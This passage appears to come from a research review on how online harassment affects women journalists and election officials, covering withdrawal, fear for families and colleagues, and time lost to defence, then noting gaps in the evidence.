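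The evidence for three channels comes from victims' accounts and news reports. The first is withdrawal from public view, which 38 per cent of the women journalists in 2020 reported. The second is fear among families and colleagues. Glenn and colleagues found ten threats to officials' families in the articles they examined, and 52 per cent of election officials worried about the safety of their colleagues and staff. An Indian environmental journalist told Posetti and colleagues that she and others were withdrawing from investigative reporting after political activists confronted her relatives. The third is time lost to defence. In 2020, 11 per cent of women journalists had missed work because of online violence. Legal action over such violence also takes time, even when it succeeds, and 14 per cent had taken it by 2025, up from 8 per cent.

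No study described here measured whether harassment led insurers to raise their prices, or employers and professional bodies to impose new rules on staff. None found officials making more lenient decisions out of fear. The Italian study found that better-paid officials became stricter even as criminals attacked them more. It measured their decisions using public contracts, and researchers could look for leniency in health inspections or building permits in the same way.
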